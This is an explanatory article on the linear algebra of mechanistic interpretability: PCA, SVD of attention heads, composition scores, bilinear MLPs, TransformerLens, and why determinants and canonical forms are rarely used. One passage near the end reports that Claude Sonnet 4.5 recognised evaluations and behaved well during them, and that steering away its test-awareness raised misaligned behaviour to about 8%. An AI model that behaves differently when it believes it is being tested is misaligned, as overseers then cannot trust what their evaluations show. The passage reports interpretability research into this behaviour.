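Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Put n activations in the rows of a matrix X, after subtracting their average from each one. The scores along a direction d of length one are the entries of Xd, and their average is zero. Their variance is therefore the average of their squares:

$$\frac{1}{n} \lVert Xd \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\, d^T X^T X\, d$$

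The direction of greatest variance is the right singular vector of X with the largest singular value σ, and the variance along it is σ²/n. Each later singular vector gives the largest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For example, the direction along which Lu and colleagues' role vectors vary most is a first principal component.

Forgetting to subtract the average before running SVD can give a completely different top direction. For example, the four activations (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 3) and (10, −3) have an average of (10, 0). After centring they are (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), so 90% of the variance lies along (0, 1). SVD of the original points instead returns (1, 0) as the top direction and attributes 96% of the total squared length to it. That direction points from zero to the average, and only 10% of the variance lies along it. The mistake is easy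 to miss because the program reports no error and 96% looks like a strong result.

Weight matrices don't need centring when the aim is to study the map itself, because subtracting the average row would change that map.

Elhage and colleagues applied PCA to their models' token embeddings and unembeddings. In models with a large residual stream, both were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free to carry information between layers.

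### Composition between heads

A later head reads a stream that contains the outputs of earlier heads, so the effect of one head on another is a further matrix product. Let head 1 come before head 2, with superscripts for head numbers, not powers. If head 2 copies what head 1 wrote, the combined effect is $W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition. If head 1's output influences the keys of head 2, the product is $W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$, called K-composition. If it influences the queries, the product is $(W_{QK}^{2})^T W_{OV}^{1}$, called Q-composition.

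K-composition explains induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry". At "Potter", a head in the first layer copies information about the previous token, "Harry", into the stream. An induction head in the second layer uses this information in its key for that position. At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches that key, so the head attends to "Potter" and raises its logit. Elhage and colleagues found that these heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language can't help.

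To measure composition, they used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values:

$$\frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

$W_1$ is the OV matrix of the earlier head, and $W_2$ is the relevant matrix of the later one. The score is between 0 and 1. M writes only along (3, 1), so its score is 1 with a head that reads only along (3, 1) and 0 with a head that reads only along the perpendicular direction (1, −3).

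Elhage and colleagues later corrected one of their diagrams of these scores because their software had reordered the factors of a product to save time. That reordering preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For example, R is the column (2, 0) times the row (0 1) and has norm 2, but the product in the other order is 0. The corrected diagram showed more composition than the original. Two induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

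*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) argues that even a correctly computed score has weaknesses, mainly that large singular values dominate it. Suppose an early head writes along (1, 0, 0) with strength 10 and along (0, 1, 0) with strength 1. A later head that reads equally along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) scores 0.70, while one that reads equally along (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) scores 0.07, even though both share exactly one dimension with the early head.

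They propose the projection kernel, which ignores strengths. It replaces each head's weights with an orthonormal basis, multiplies the transpose of one basis matrix by the other, and sums the squared entries of the product. The result is 1 for both pairs above. For two 64-dimensional subspaces, it ranges from 0 when they are perpendicular to 64 when they are identical.

In GPT-2 small, the head pairs with the highest projection kernels included more of the known connections in the "John and Mary" circuit than those with the highest composition scores. One such pair links a head that suppresses the repeated name to a head that copies the remaining one. The correlation between the two measures was 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Some of that drop occurs because selecting pairs that score high on at least one measure lowers the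 correlation by itself. The circuit also comes from a single task, so a high-scoring pair outside it may be useful in other tasks. A drawback of the projection kernel is that it ignores strength, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its strongest one.

### Reading singular vectors as tokens

The output directions of an OV matrix lie in the residual stream, so one can take their dot products with every token's unembedding vector and list the highest-scoring tokens. In 2022, researchers did this for GPT-2 medium and found that many of the lists had an obvious theme. For example, one direction in a late head gave words about fire. The method also worked for MLP matrices, but much less well for QK matrices, and random matrices gave no themes.

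When the researchers had GPT-3 label the lists from the MLP matrices of three GPT-2 models, it identified a shared meaning for about 70–80% of the 30 strongest directions. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to produce themes that the lists didn't have, and a second automatic check caught only some of them. Removing the "fire" piece from one head's OV matrix gave better evidence. After a prompt whose expected next word was "fire", this lowered the word's probability much more than removing other pieces did. But removing one piece from one head rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

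Critics pointed out that singular vectors are unstable when singular values are nearly equal. These two matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has singular directions along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a tiny change in the weights has turned the directions by 45°. When several singular values are close together, the individual singular vectors may not be meaningful, even though the subspace they span is.

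Superposition causes another problem, because SVD returns only perpendicular directions and no more of them than the matrix's rank. Suppose a head copies two features along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), which are 60° apart. Its OV matrix is the sum of two rank-1 matrices, one for each feature. The singular directions of that sum are (0.866, 0.5), which is halfway between the features, and the perpendicular direction (−0.5, 0.866). They span the same plane as the features, but neither matches a feature.

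### Do heads use their singular vectors?

Later work tested whether singular directions affect a model's behavior, not just whether people can interpret them. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave every singular direction in the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of the direction to keep. They trained these numbers to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible.

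For "John and Mary" sentences, about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. For choosing between "he" and "she", 3% of the directions gave 75% accuracy, compared with the full model's 77%. The results were less convincing on a task about predicting larger numbers, where the reduced model had an exact-match score of 0.33. The selected directions preserved the predictions better than those with the largest singular values.

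Ahmad and colleagues then examined one of the heads that copy names. Its top direction responded mainly to the first token of the text. The 7th direction separated people from actions, with scores of 2.87 for "Jerry" and −4.33 for "went", and the 28th responded to names. These labels are based on scores on examples, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge they haven't fully established what each direction causes.

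For QK matrices, SVD gives an exact breakdown of the score for a pair of tokens:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A term is large only if the first token has a large component along $u_k$ and the second has one along the matching $v_k$. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used this sum to find which parts of the stream caused a head to attend where it did. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also builds on the SVD of the QK matrix.

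*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines why singular vectors might correspond to features, using a toy model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and had one attention head. The head was trained to attend when one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, its QK matrix had one large singular value, and the matching singular vectors pointed along the two features. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others. This partly answers the objection from superposition, since training may make the features that a head needs perpendicular even when most features aren't.

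They also proved that, in an idealised version of this setting, the trained QK matrix has rank 1. Its singular vectors point along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y$, where x and y are the two features, and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are matrices that describe how the features on each side are spread. The inverse has much the same role here as in LEACE. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular vectors point exactly along x and y; otherwise they are tilted away from them. In toy models with features about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the singular vectors and the features stayed above 0.75.

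Nobody knows a real model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms of the sum account for most of the attention. This should happen if heads attend because of a few features and those features align with singular vectors. In Pythia-160M, on "John and Mary" sentences, one to four of a head's 64 singular vectors were typically enough to explain why it preferred one token to the others. The concentration grew during training. It disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, so low rank alone doesn't explain it.

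The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix responds to a direction, but the score also depends on how much of that direction the activations contain. A newcomer who looks only at the top few singular vectors may therefore miss the ones that matter for a given prompt.

Franco and colleagues didn't examine features in real models directly, and their main results concern heads with fewer relevant features than dimensions. When they gave the toy head more features than dimensions, some features shared singular vectors. We would expect only a few large terms if singular vectors were features, but finding only a few doesn't show that each vector stands for one concept.

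In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied ten language models and measured how much information a word carries by how far it moves a model's answers to 150 questions from the average answer. Specific words such as "Newton" carried more information than words such as "he". The activations of informative words also had larger components along the singular vectors that OV matrices read from, which allows the matrices to write more of these words' content into other words.

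### Eigenvectors in bilinear MLPs

MLP layers are harder to analyse than attention heads because a nonlinear function separates their two matrices. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided the problem by changing the architecture. Each neuron in a bilinear MLP takes two dot products with the input and multiplies them together, with no GELU or ReLU. If a neuron reads along w and v, its value is

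$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^T (w v^T)\, x$$

Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of such values, so it also has the form $x^T Q x$ for some matrix Q. (This Q has nothing to do with rotations.) Replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose doesn't change the result, because x appears on both sides. This average is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$ of length one, and the output becomes

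$$x^T Q x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (v_k \cdot x)^2$$

The matrix R, whose eigenvalues were all zero, shows why this step helps. For x = (a, b), $x^T R x$ is 2ab, which is nonzero only when both features are present. Averaging R with its transpose gives a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and

$$2ab = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)^2$$

If only one feature is present, the two terms cancel. If both are present with strength 1, the first term is 2 and the second is 0.

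Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature was active when a negation occurred together with negative sentiment, as in "not bad", and it raised the logits of positive words. Its matrix had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. They say they picked this example for its clarity, but across three language models, two eigenvectors approximated most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where those features were active.

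On images of handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors for each digit resembled strokes of that digit, and a few per digit gave almost the same accuracy as the full model. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors, without running the model, to construct patterns that made it misread other digits.

The method doesn't apply to GPT-2 or most current models, because their MLP layers include a nonlinear function. Switching to bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only a little. Bilinear models reached the same loss when trained for the same time, and a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. In deep models, researchers also need to know which output features to study. Pearce and colleagues got theirs from sparse autoencoders, which have to be trained on activations. The eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so when an output depends on many of them, they may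 mix concepts as singular vectors do.

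## What do researchers' accounts, software and papers show in use?

The methods covered so far show what SVD and eigenvalues can do, but not how often researchers need them. A search found no survey of the mathematics that interpretability researchers use. The closest match was Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025), which invites researchers to an interview about their experiences with mechanistic interpretability. It contains no results and doesn't list mathematics among its topics.

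The remaining evidence comes from personal accounts, learners' logs, software and papers. It suggests that nearly everyone in the field uses averages, dot products and matrix products, that SVD is fairly common, and that eigenvalues are rare. None of it measures use directly, and some of it is quite weak.

### Researchers' accounts

One member of the team behind *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who had studied pure mathematics, wrote in a forum comment that the job was mostly thinking up experiments, writing code, running it and learning from the results. They said that having good intuitions about linear algebra or gradients, and working through algebra, had been really useful "a handful of times".

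That sounds like very little, since the same comment calls a neural network "just a stack of matrix multiplications". The researcher was probably counting only the times when the mathematics took deliberate thought. Someone fluent in linear algebra hardly notices using it to check that two matrices have compatible shapes or to read a dot product as a similarity. Accounts like this one therefore tend to understate how much elementary linear algebra the work involves.

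Other accounts may overstate how much a favourite tool is used. In a long forum tutorial on SVD, a researcher who was doing a lot of mechanistic interpretability at the time called it a key concept for understanding transformers, because they contain very large matrices of low rank. The reason is sound, but people who write tutorials on SVD probably value it more than most of their colleagues do.

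In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he considered simple and boring but effective. Probes need little more than dot products.

More advanced mathematics seems to play a smaller part. The forum post *On developing a mathematical theory of interpretability* describes the role of serious mathematics in the field as "primarily reactive", with mathematicians adding rigour afterwards or building narrow models of what others have already observed. The post attributes this partly to theory moving more slowly than engineering, and suggests that the best applied mathematics works differently. This is one person's impression, but it fits the newcomers' guides, none of which require proofs.

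### Learners' logs

Ziyue Wang's *ARENA learning experience* records 42.7 hours of self-study in 2023. Wang spent 16 hours on reinforcement learning, 10 on training at scale, 8.7 on fundamentals and 8 on transformers and interpretability. Interpretability took 5 of those 8 hours and covered induction heads and TransformerLens.

Wang skipped the first exercise, on ray tracing, as "too advanced to be necessary". Ray tracing works out where rays of light hit objects. Finding where a ray meets a triangle involves solving three linear equations with three unknowns, a standard task in a first linear algebra course. Wang still started on interpretability, but found parts of it hard and skipped some of those exercises too. Wang doesn't say in the log whether mathematics was the difficulty, so the log isn't evidence that the ray-tracing exercise would have been a waste of time.

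Another learner discovered AI safety in June 2025, while writing a master's thesis, and worked through much of the same course. The most useful lesson from building GPT-2 came from a subtle bug. The program should have added each layer's output to the unchanged residual stream x, computing x + f(N(x)), where N is layer normalisation and f is the layer. It computed N(x) + f(N(x)) instead. The shapes were correct, so the program ran, but the model did worse. The learner's blog post also covers the einops library, attention as a similarity between vectors, QK and OV circuits, and sparse autoencoders, but doesn't mention SVD or eigenvalues.

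Learners may also misjudge what they know. One person following Nanda's guide reported already having "a decent understanding of linear algebra and all the mathematical tools needed", but then found *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* too complicated. This may be because the learner was only just starting to read about transformers. But a learner can also know what a matrix product is without immediately seeing why someone would multiply $W_O$ by $W_V$.

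Software now lets people run some methods without knowing any of the mathematics. Before designing a tool for non-experts, the *PatchLens* (2026) team held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens already score highest there. They worked through a tutorial with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and then explored their own questions.

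The students found interesting things but couldn't generalise them. Several declined to give an opinion on interpretability techniques, or said they trusted the logit lens because of talks with the workshop's facilitators rather than because of its output. So running a method is much easier than judging its results. The workshop doesn't show how much linear algebra would have helped, because the students also lacked experience with language models and experiments.

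### The linear algebra in TransformerLens

TransformerLens, the library behind the logit-difference example above, has a class named FactoredMatrix for products of two matrices. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) contains its complete source code. These are its mathematical functions, for a product AB:

| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| `@` | product with a vector, a matrix or another factored matrix |
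| `AB`, `BA` | the full product and the reversed product |
| `T` | transpose |
| `svd`, `U`, `S`, `Vh` | singular value decomposition and its parts |
| `eigenvalues` | eigenvalues of AB, computed from BA |
| `norm` | Frobenius norm, computed from the singular values |
| `make_even` | the same product, with its strength shared equally between the factors |
| `collapse_l`, `collapse_r` | a smaller matrix, without the output or input directions |

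The class can also multiply by a number, select entries and report the matrix's shape.

SVD shows why such a class is useful, since a head's token-to-token OV matrix is huge but its two factors are not. The program starts with the SVD of each factor, $A = U_a \Sigma_a V_a^T$ and $B = U_b \Sigma_b V_b^T$, so that

$$AB = U_a \left( \Sigma_a V_a^T U_b \Sigma_b \right) V_b^T$$

For a head in GPT-2 small, the matrix in brackets is only 64 × 64, and the program can compute the SVD of AB from it without building the huge matrix AB. If the small matrix has the SVD $U_m \Sigma_m V_m^T$, then AB has the singular values in $\Sigma_m$, its output directions are the columns of $U_a U_m$, and its input directions are the columns of $V_b V_m$. This works because $U_a$ and $V_b$ have perpendicular columns of length one, and multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix preserves that property.

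For the small matrix M, the factors are the column (3, 1) and the row (1 2), with singular values √10 and √5. The bracket is the single number √10 × √5 = √50, which is the singular value of M.

Doubling one factor of M and halving the other leaves their product unchanged. The `make_even` function replaces the factors, which have lengths 3.16 and 2.24, with factors that both have length 2.66.

The class has no function for the determinant, trace, rank, inverse or any canonical form, and it doesn't return eigenvectors. The PyTorch function it calls computes both eigenvalues and eigenvectors, but the class keeps only the eigenvalues, which are enough for the copying test.

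These omissions are only weak evidence that nobody needs the missing operations, because PyTorch itself can compute determinants, inverses and QR decompositions in one line each. The inventory shows which operations the developers thought worth making convenient for products of weight matrices, but not how often anybody calls each function.

Other software puts less emphasis on weights. *nnterp* (2025), a paper on a newer library, contrasts TransformerLens, which has its own implementations of language models, with NNsight, which wraps existing ones and lets researchers intercept and change activations as the models run. NNsight therefore mainly provides access to a model, and its users can do the mathematics in PyTorch. Nanda's 2025 guide offers newcomers a choice of these two, with NNsight as the option for larger models. A newcomer who chose NNsight could complete a project without encountering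 a factored matrix.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments. Its library provides a broader inventory, with 32 methods in eleven families. Some read concepts as directions in activation space, and others train probes on the residual stream or on the features of sparse autoencoders. Another family subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights to represent what the model learned during fine-tuning. These methods depend mostly on subtraction and dot products. The library shows only which methods are available, not how much researchers use them.

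### Eight recent papers

Papers are better evidence, because they describe what someone did. The table below covers eight from 2025 and 2026. Four came from searches for recent descriptions of interpretability methods. The other four, two on activations and two on weights, were used in earlier sections to explain linear algebra, so they use more of it than average. None was chosen for its citation count. The table therefore shows the range of operations, but not how common each one is. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability published in 2025 at just three venues.

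Two of the new papers rely on activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and see how the output changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) calls patching the methodological core of mechanistic interpretability and combines it with probes and sparse autoencoders. Patching itself requires no linear algebra beyond knowing which vector to swap.

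*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) first looks for attention heads whose removal reduces the model's performance more on one family of prompts than on others. It then uses linear probes and SVD to describe the information in selected activations, and patching to test whether an activation can carry a computation from one prompt to another. Even an easily interpreted SVD direction counts only as a description until an intervention shows that the model uses it.

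Testing every possible patch is slow, because the number of tests grows with the number of layers, tokens and components. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) describes a common shortcut, which estimates the effect of a patch as the dot product of the change in the activation with the gradient of the output. Suppose a patch changes an activation from (2, 1) to (3, 3), and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The change is (1, 2), so the estimated effect on the output is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The paper also treats patching as a problem about Green functions, which no newcomers' guide mentions. Physicists use these functions to describe how a push at one place affects a system elsewhere.

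*CAST* (2025) estimates a matrix that describes how a whole layer transforms its input as the model runs, and applies SVD to that matrix.

| Paper | What it analyses | Main linear algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | activations | averages, subtraction, dot products |
| Lu and colleagues | activations | averages, cosine similarity, PCA |
| *From Correlation to Cause* | activations | linear probes, sparse autoencoders |
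| *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* | activations | linear probes, SVD |
| *Transformer Field Theory* | activations | dot products with gradients, Green functions |
| *CAST* | layers, as estimated matrices | SVD |
| Ahmad and colleagues | weights | matrix products, SVD |
| Pearce and colleagues | weights | eigenvectors of symmetric matrices |

Four of the eight use SVD or the closely related PCA, and only one of those four applies it to weights. This suggests that SVD is useful even to researchers who never look at a weight matrix. Only Pearce and colleagues use eigenvectors as their main tool, and they had to change the model's architecture to do so.

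*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on the syntactic abilities of language models. It classed 140 of them as mechanistic, and these used more than 80 different methods. Even in this group, the two most frequent methods were behavioural tests, which look only at a model's output, and probing. This is the best available evidence that simple methods dominate, but it covers only syntax, and 30% of the results concern one older model, BERT. It also records the methods' names but not the mathematics they use.

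In papers, as in personal accounts, researchers rarely explain what they expect every reader to know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes an appendix on mathematical foundations. The appendix explains causal inference, information theory and a measure of model complexity called the local learning coefficient, but has no section on linear algebra. Yet the survey's list of symbols includes inner products, three ways of measuring a vector's size and the shapes of all the main weight matrices. The appendix presumably omits linear algebra because readers need it from the start. Counting the topics that papers explain would therefore miss the most heavily used ones.

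### From reading weights to working with activations

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues explained small models largely by multiplying and inspecting their weights. Newcomers now meet more methods that work on activations. The interpretability topics for ARENA's autumn 2026 programme include steering vectors, linear probes and "pragmatic interpretability", alongside induction heads and the "John and Mary" circuit. The course still includes some work on weights, since students need to understand the QK and OV products to study induction heads.

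Nanda's 2025 guide goes further. It names four techniques that every newcomer should be able to program and two that are nice to have:

| Technique | Status | Linear algebra needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | essential | replacing one vector with another |
| Linear probes | essential | dot products |
| Using sparse autoencoders | essential | matrix products |
| Finding the texts that activate a feature most | essential | dot products, then sorting |
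| Steering vectors | nice to have | averages and addition |
| Direct logit attribution | nice to have | dot products |

None of the six techniques requires eigenvalues or SVD to program, although the same guide gives SVD as its first example of what to understand in linear algebra. The two pieces of advice are compatible because SVD helps people explore activations and understand low-rank matrices.

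The guide also suggests an exercise that needs little mathematics and could serve as a first experiment. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then uses the difference between the two sets' average activations to steer a model such as GPT-2 small. Another language model rates whether the steered model's text sounds happier.

Leading researchers have moved in the same direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains that Nanda's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks because progress was disappointing. The team now prefers problems whose solutions it can test on current models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* likewise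 defines pragmatic interpretability by its use of lightweight tools such as steering and probing.

Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but partly because it recognised the tests and behaved well during them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

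According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, a "persona vector" is the average for texts that show a personality trait minus the average for texts that don't, and subtracting this vector suppresses the trait. Researchers later extracted ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

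This shift reduces the need for eigenvalues more than the need for SVD. Researchers mainly used eigenvalues to test whether OV matrices copy, and someone who only probes and steers doesn't need that test. SVD is less useful for studying weights after the shift, but it is still used to find the main directions in a set of activations. Statistical habits also become more important, such as subtracting the right average and comparing with random directions.

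Research on activations began before most of the work on transformer weights, though, and research on weights continues. Barez and colleagues note that Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the activations of a small recurrent network in 1991, and that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. Several of the papers on weights cited in earlier sections date from 2026.

Syntax research, by contrast, has moved away from probing. Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies of models like BERT fell from 27 in 2022, when an influential critique appeared, to 11 the next year. Critics objected that a model may not use the information a probe detects. That matters a great deal to someone studying how a model handles grammar, but less for a safety monitor, which only has to detect a problem reliably. This may be why Nanda came to favour probes as others were abandoning them.

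*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that a field that judges its methods by practical results will keep those that score well, even if they don't produce understanding. The steering vector that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this concern, because it didn't explain how the model recognised a test. Researchers who want that kind of explanation may still need to study how the weights produce the activations, and matrix products and SVD remain everyday tools for that work.

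## Which parts of a standard course rarely come up, and why?

Determinants, canonical forms, row reduction by hand and the more abstract parts of vector space theory rarely come up in interpretability. Most of them need a matrix that is square, has exact entries or is small enough to work through on paper, while a model's weight matrices are mostly large and rectangular, with rounded entries. Determinants do appear in some probability formulas, usually inside a logarithm, and one line of research on small networks depends on representation theory, which first courses don't cover.

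### Determinants

Only square matrices have a determinant, and none of the weight matrices listed earlier for GPT-2 small are square. The OV matrices are square, but their low rank makes the determinant zero for all 144 heads, so it can't distinguish a head that copies names from one that does nothing.

The reversed product $W_V W_O$ is only 64 × 64 and usually has a nonzero determinant, equal to the product of the head's 64 nonzero eigenvalues. A head whose eigenvalues are all positive probably copies, while Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads with large negative eigenvalues delete information from the residual stream. But a copying head and a deleting head can have the same determinant, because reversing the signs of an even number of eigenvalues doesn't change their product.

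The size of a determinant also doesn't show how close a matrix is to being singular, meaning having no inverse. A square matrix is singular exactly when its determinant is zero, but a matrix with a tiny determinant can be easy to invert. For example, the matrix that multiplies every 768-dimensional vector by 0.9 has determinant $0.9^{768}$, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁶, yet dividing by 0.9 undoes it perfectly. MathWorks warns users about this in the documentation for its numerical software, MATLAB, using the 10 × 10 identity matrix multiplied by 0.0001 as an example.

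The opposite mistake is possible too. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so this one has determinant 1:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

T sends (2, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1). The 50 × 50 matrix with the same pattern also has determinant 1, but it sends a vector whose first entry is 2⁴⁸ to a vector of length 1. Subtracting about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ from its bottom-left entry would make it singular.

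The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is a better guide than the determinant to how close a matrix is to being singular. Higham (2021), in *What Is the Determinant of a Matrix?*, cites a theorem that the reciprocal of the condition number is the relative distance to the nearest singular matrix.

| Matrix | Determinant | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × identity, 768 dimensions | 7 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1 |
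| 0.0001 × identity, 10 dimensions | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 |
| Pattern of T, 50 dimensions | 1 | over 10¹⁵ |

The determinant is a poor guide to how close a matrix is to singular, even after correcting for the lengths of the columns. For a random 50 × 50 matrix, Higham divided the product of the column lengths by the determinant and got about 54 billion. A value that large would suggest a nearly singular matrix, but the condition number was only 153.

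Interpretability researchers therefore use rank and singular values instead. The condition number matters when a method inverts a matrix, as LEACE does with a covariance matrix.

### The Jordan form and other canonical forms

Changing basis turns a square matrix A into $Z^{-1}AZ$, where the columns of Z are the new basis vectors. If A has enough independent eigenvectors to form a basis, the result is diagonal, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal. Some matrices don't have enough. The earlier example R, which moved information from the second coordinate to the first, has eigenvectors along only one line. The Jordan canonical form covers every case by also allowing 1s directly above the diagonal, and R has the Jordan form

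$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jordan form is unstable. To see this, replace the bottom-left entry of J with a small number e:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ e & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (e, 0) has eigenvalues ±√e. When e goes from 0 to one millionth, the eigenvalues go from 0 to ±0.001, a thousand times the change in the matrix. The Jordan form, which had a 1 above the diagonal, becomes diagonal. The new eigenvectors, (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001), are almost parallel, so a calculation in that basis can magnify rounding errors about a thousandfold. The singular values hardly change, going from 1 and 0 to 1 and 0.000001. In general, a singular value changes by at most the largest singular value of the change to the matrix.

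Cleve Moler's *The Jordan Canonical Form Just Doesn’t Compute* (MathWorks, 2018) calls the form "wildly sensitive to perturbation" and explains that MATLAB avoids it for this reason. In one example, all five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix are zero. The largest entry is 93,365, but changing another entry from −69 to −70 gives five different eigenvalues, one of them −10.6. Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) explains more generally that eigenvalues become more sensitive as a matrix approaches one where their sensitivity is infinite.

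An interpretability researcher would learn little from even an exact Jordan form. R and R divided by 1,000 have the same Jordan form, because the new basis vectors can be rescaled to cancel the factor of 1,000. The Jordan form of a trained OV matrix would almost certainly have no 1s above the diagonal, since these require exact coincidences among the weights, so it would just list the matrix's eigenvalues.

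The Jordan form is most useful for applying the same matrix many times, or for solving differential equations, where a matrix acts continuously. A transformer normally applies each weight matrix once to each vector, then applies a different matrix.

SVD is the usual replacement because it works for matrices of any shape and preserves how strongly the matrix scales each direction. When the input and output spaces must share a basis, one can use the Schur form, which is triangular with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. It needs only an orthonormal change of basis (a complex one if the eigenvalues are complex), so it doesn't magnify errors. R is already in Schur form, so its 2 stays unchanged.

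The rational canonical form, which some courses teach as a way to avoid computing eigenvalues, is also unstable. The 2 × 2 identity matrix is its own rational form, but replacing its top-right 0 with any nonzero number, however small, changes the form to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Row reduction and Cramer's rule

Row reduction solves linear equations by subtracting multiples of one row from another until the matrix is triangular. Students also use it to find rank by counting the nonzero rows that remain. This works for small whole numbers, but rounding gives almost every large matrix full rank. SVD shows how close each dimension is to disappearing, which row reduction can miss. For example, the 50 × 50 version of T is already triangular with 1s along its diagonal, so row reduction gives no sign that a dimension is close to disappearing. Computers still use row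 reduction to solve equations, but researchers call a function that does it for them.

Cramer's rule gives each unknown in a system of equations as one determinant divided by another. Higham considers it "of no practical use", because it is slow and magnifies rounding errors. An exception is very small systems in computer graphics. For example, *Lecture 9* of one graphics course uses the rule to find where a ray of light hits a triangle.

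ARENA's ray-tracing exercise, the one that Ziyue Wang skipped, also uses a determinant for this. If the ray starts at O and points along D, and the triangle has corners A, B and C, the equation is

$$O + sD = A + u(B - A) + v(C - A)$$

with three unknowns, s, u and v. According to HDU CS Wiki's *三角形 (Triangles)*, a Chinese translation of the exercise, the model solution puts −D, B − A and C − A in the columns of a 3 × 3 matrix. If the absolute value of its determinant is below 10⁻⁸, the program counts the ray as a miss. It replaces these matrices with the identity before solving the equations for all the rays together, because a single singular matrix would stop the calculation with an error.

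The exercise includes a triangle with corners (1, 0, −0.5), (1, −0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.5). The determinant is 0.75 for a ray along (1, 0, 0), which hits the triangle's plane head-on, and 0 for a ray along (0, 1, 0), which runs parallel to the plane. The test works well here, but MathWorks warns against using a fixed threshold. A triangle with two perpendicular sides of length 0.00005 has a determinant of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ even when a ray of length one hits it head-on, so the program would miss the triangle.

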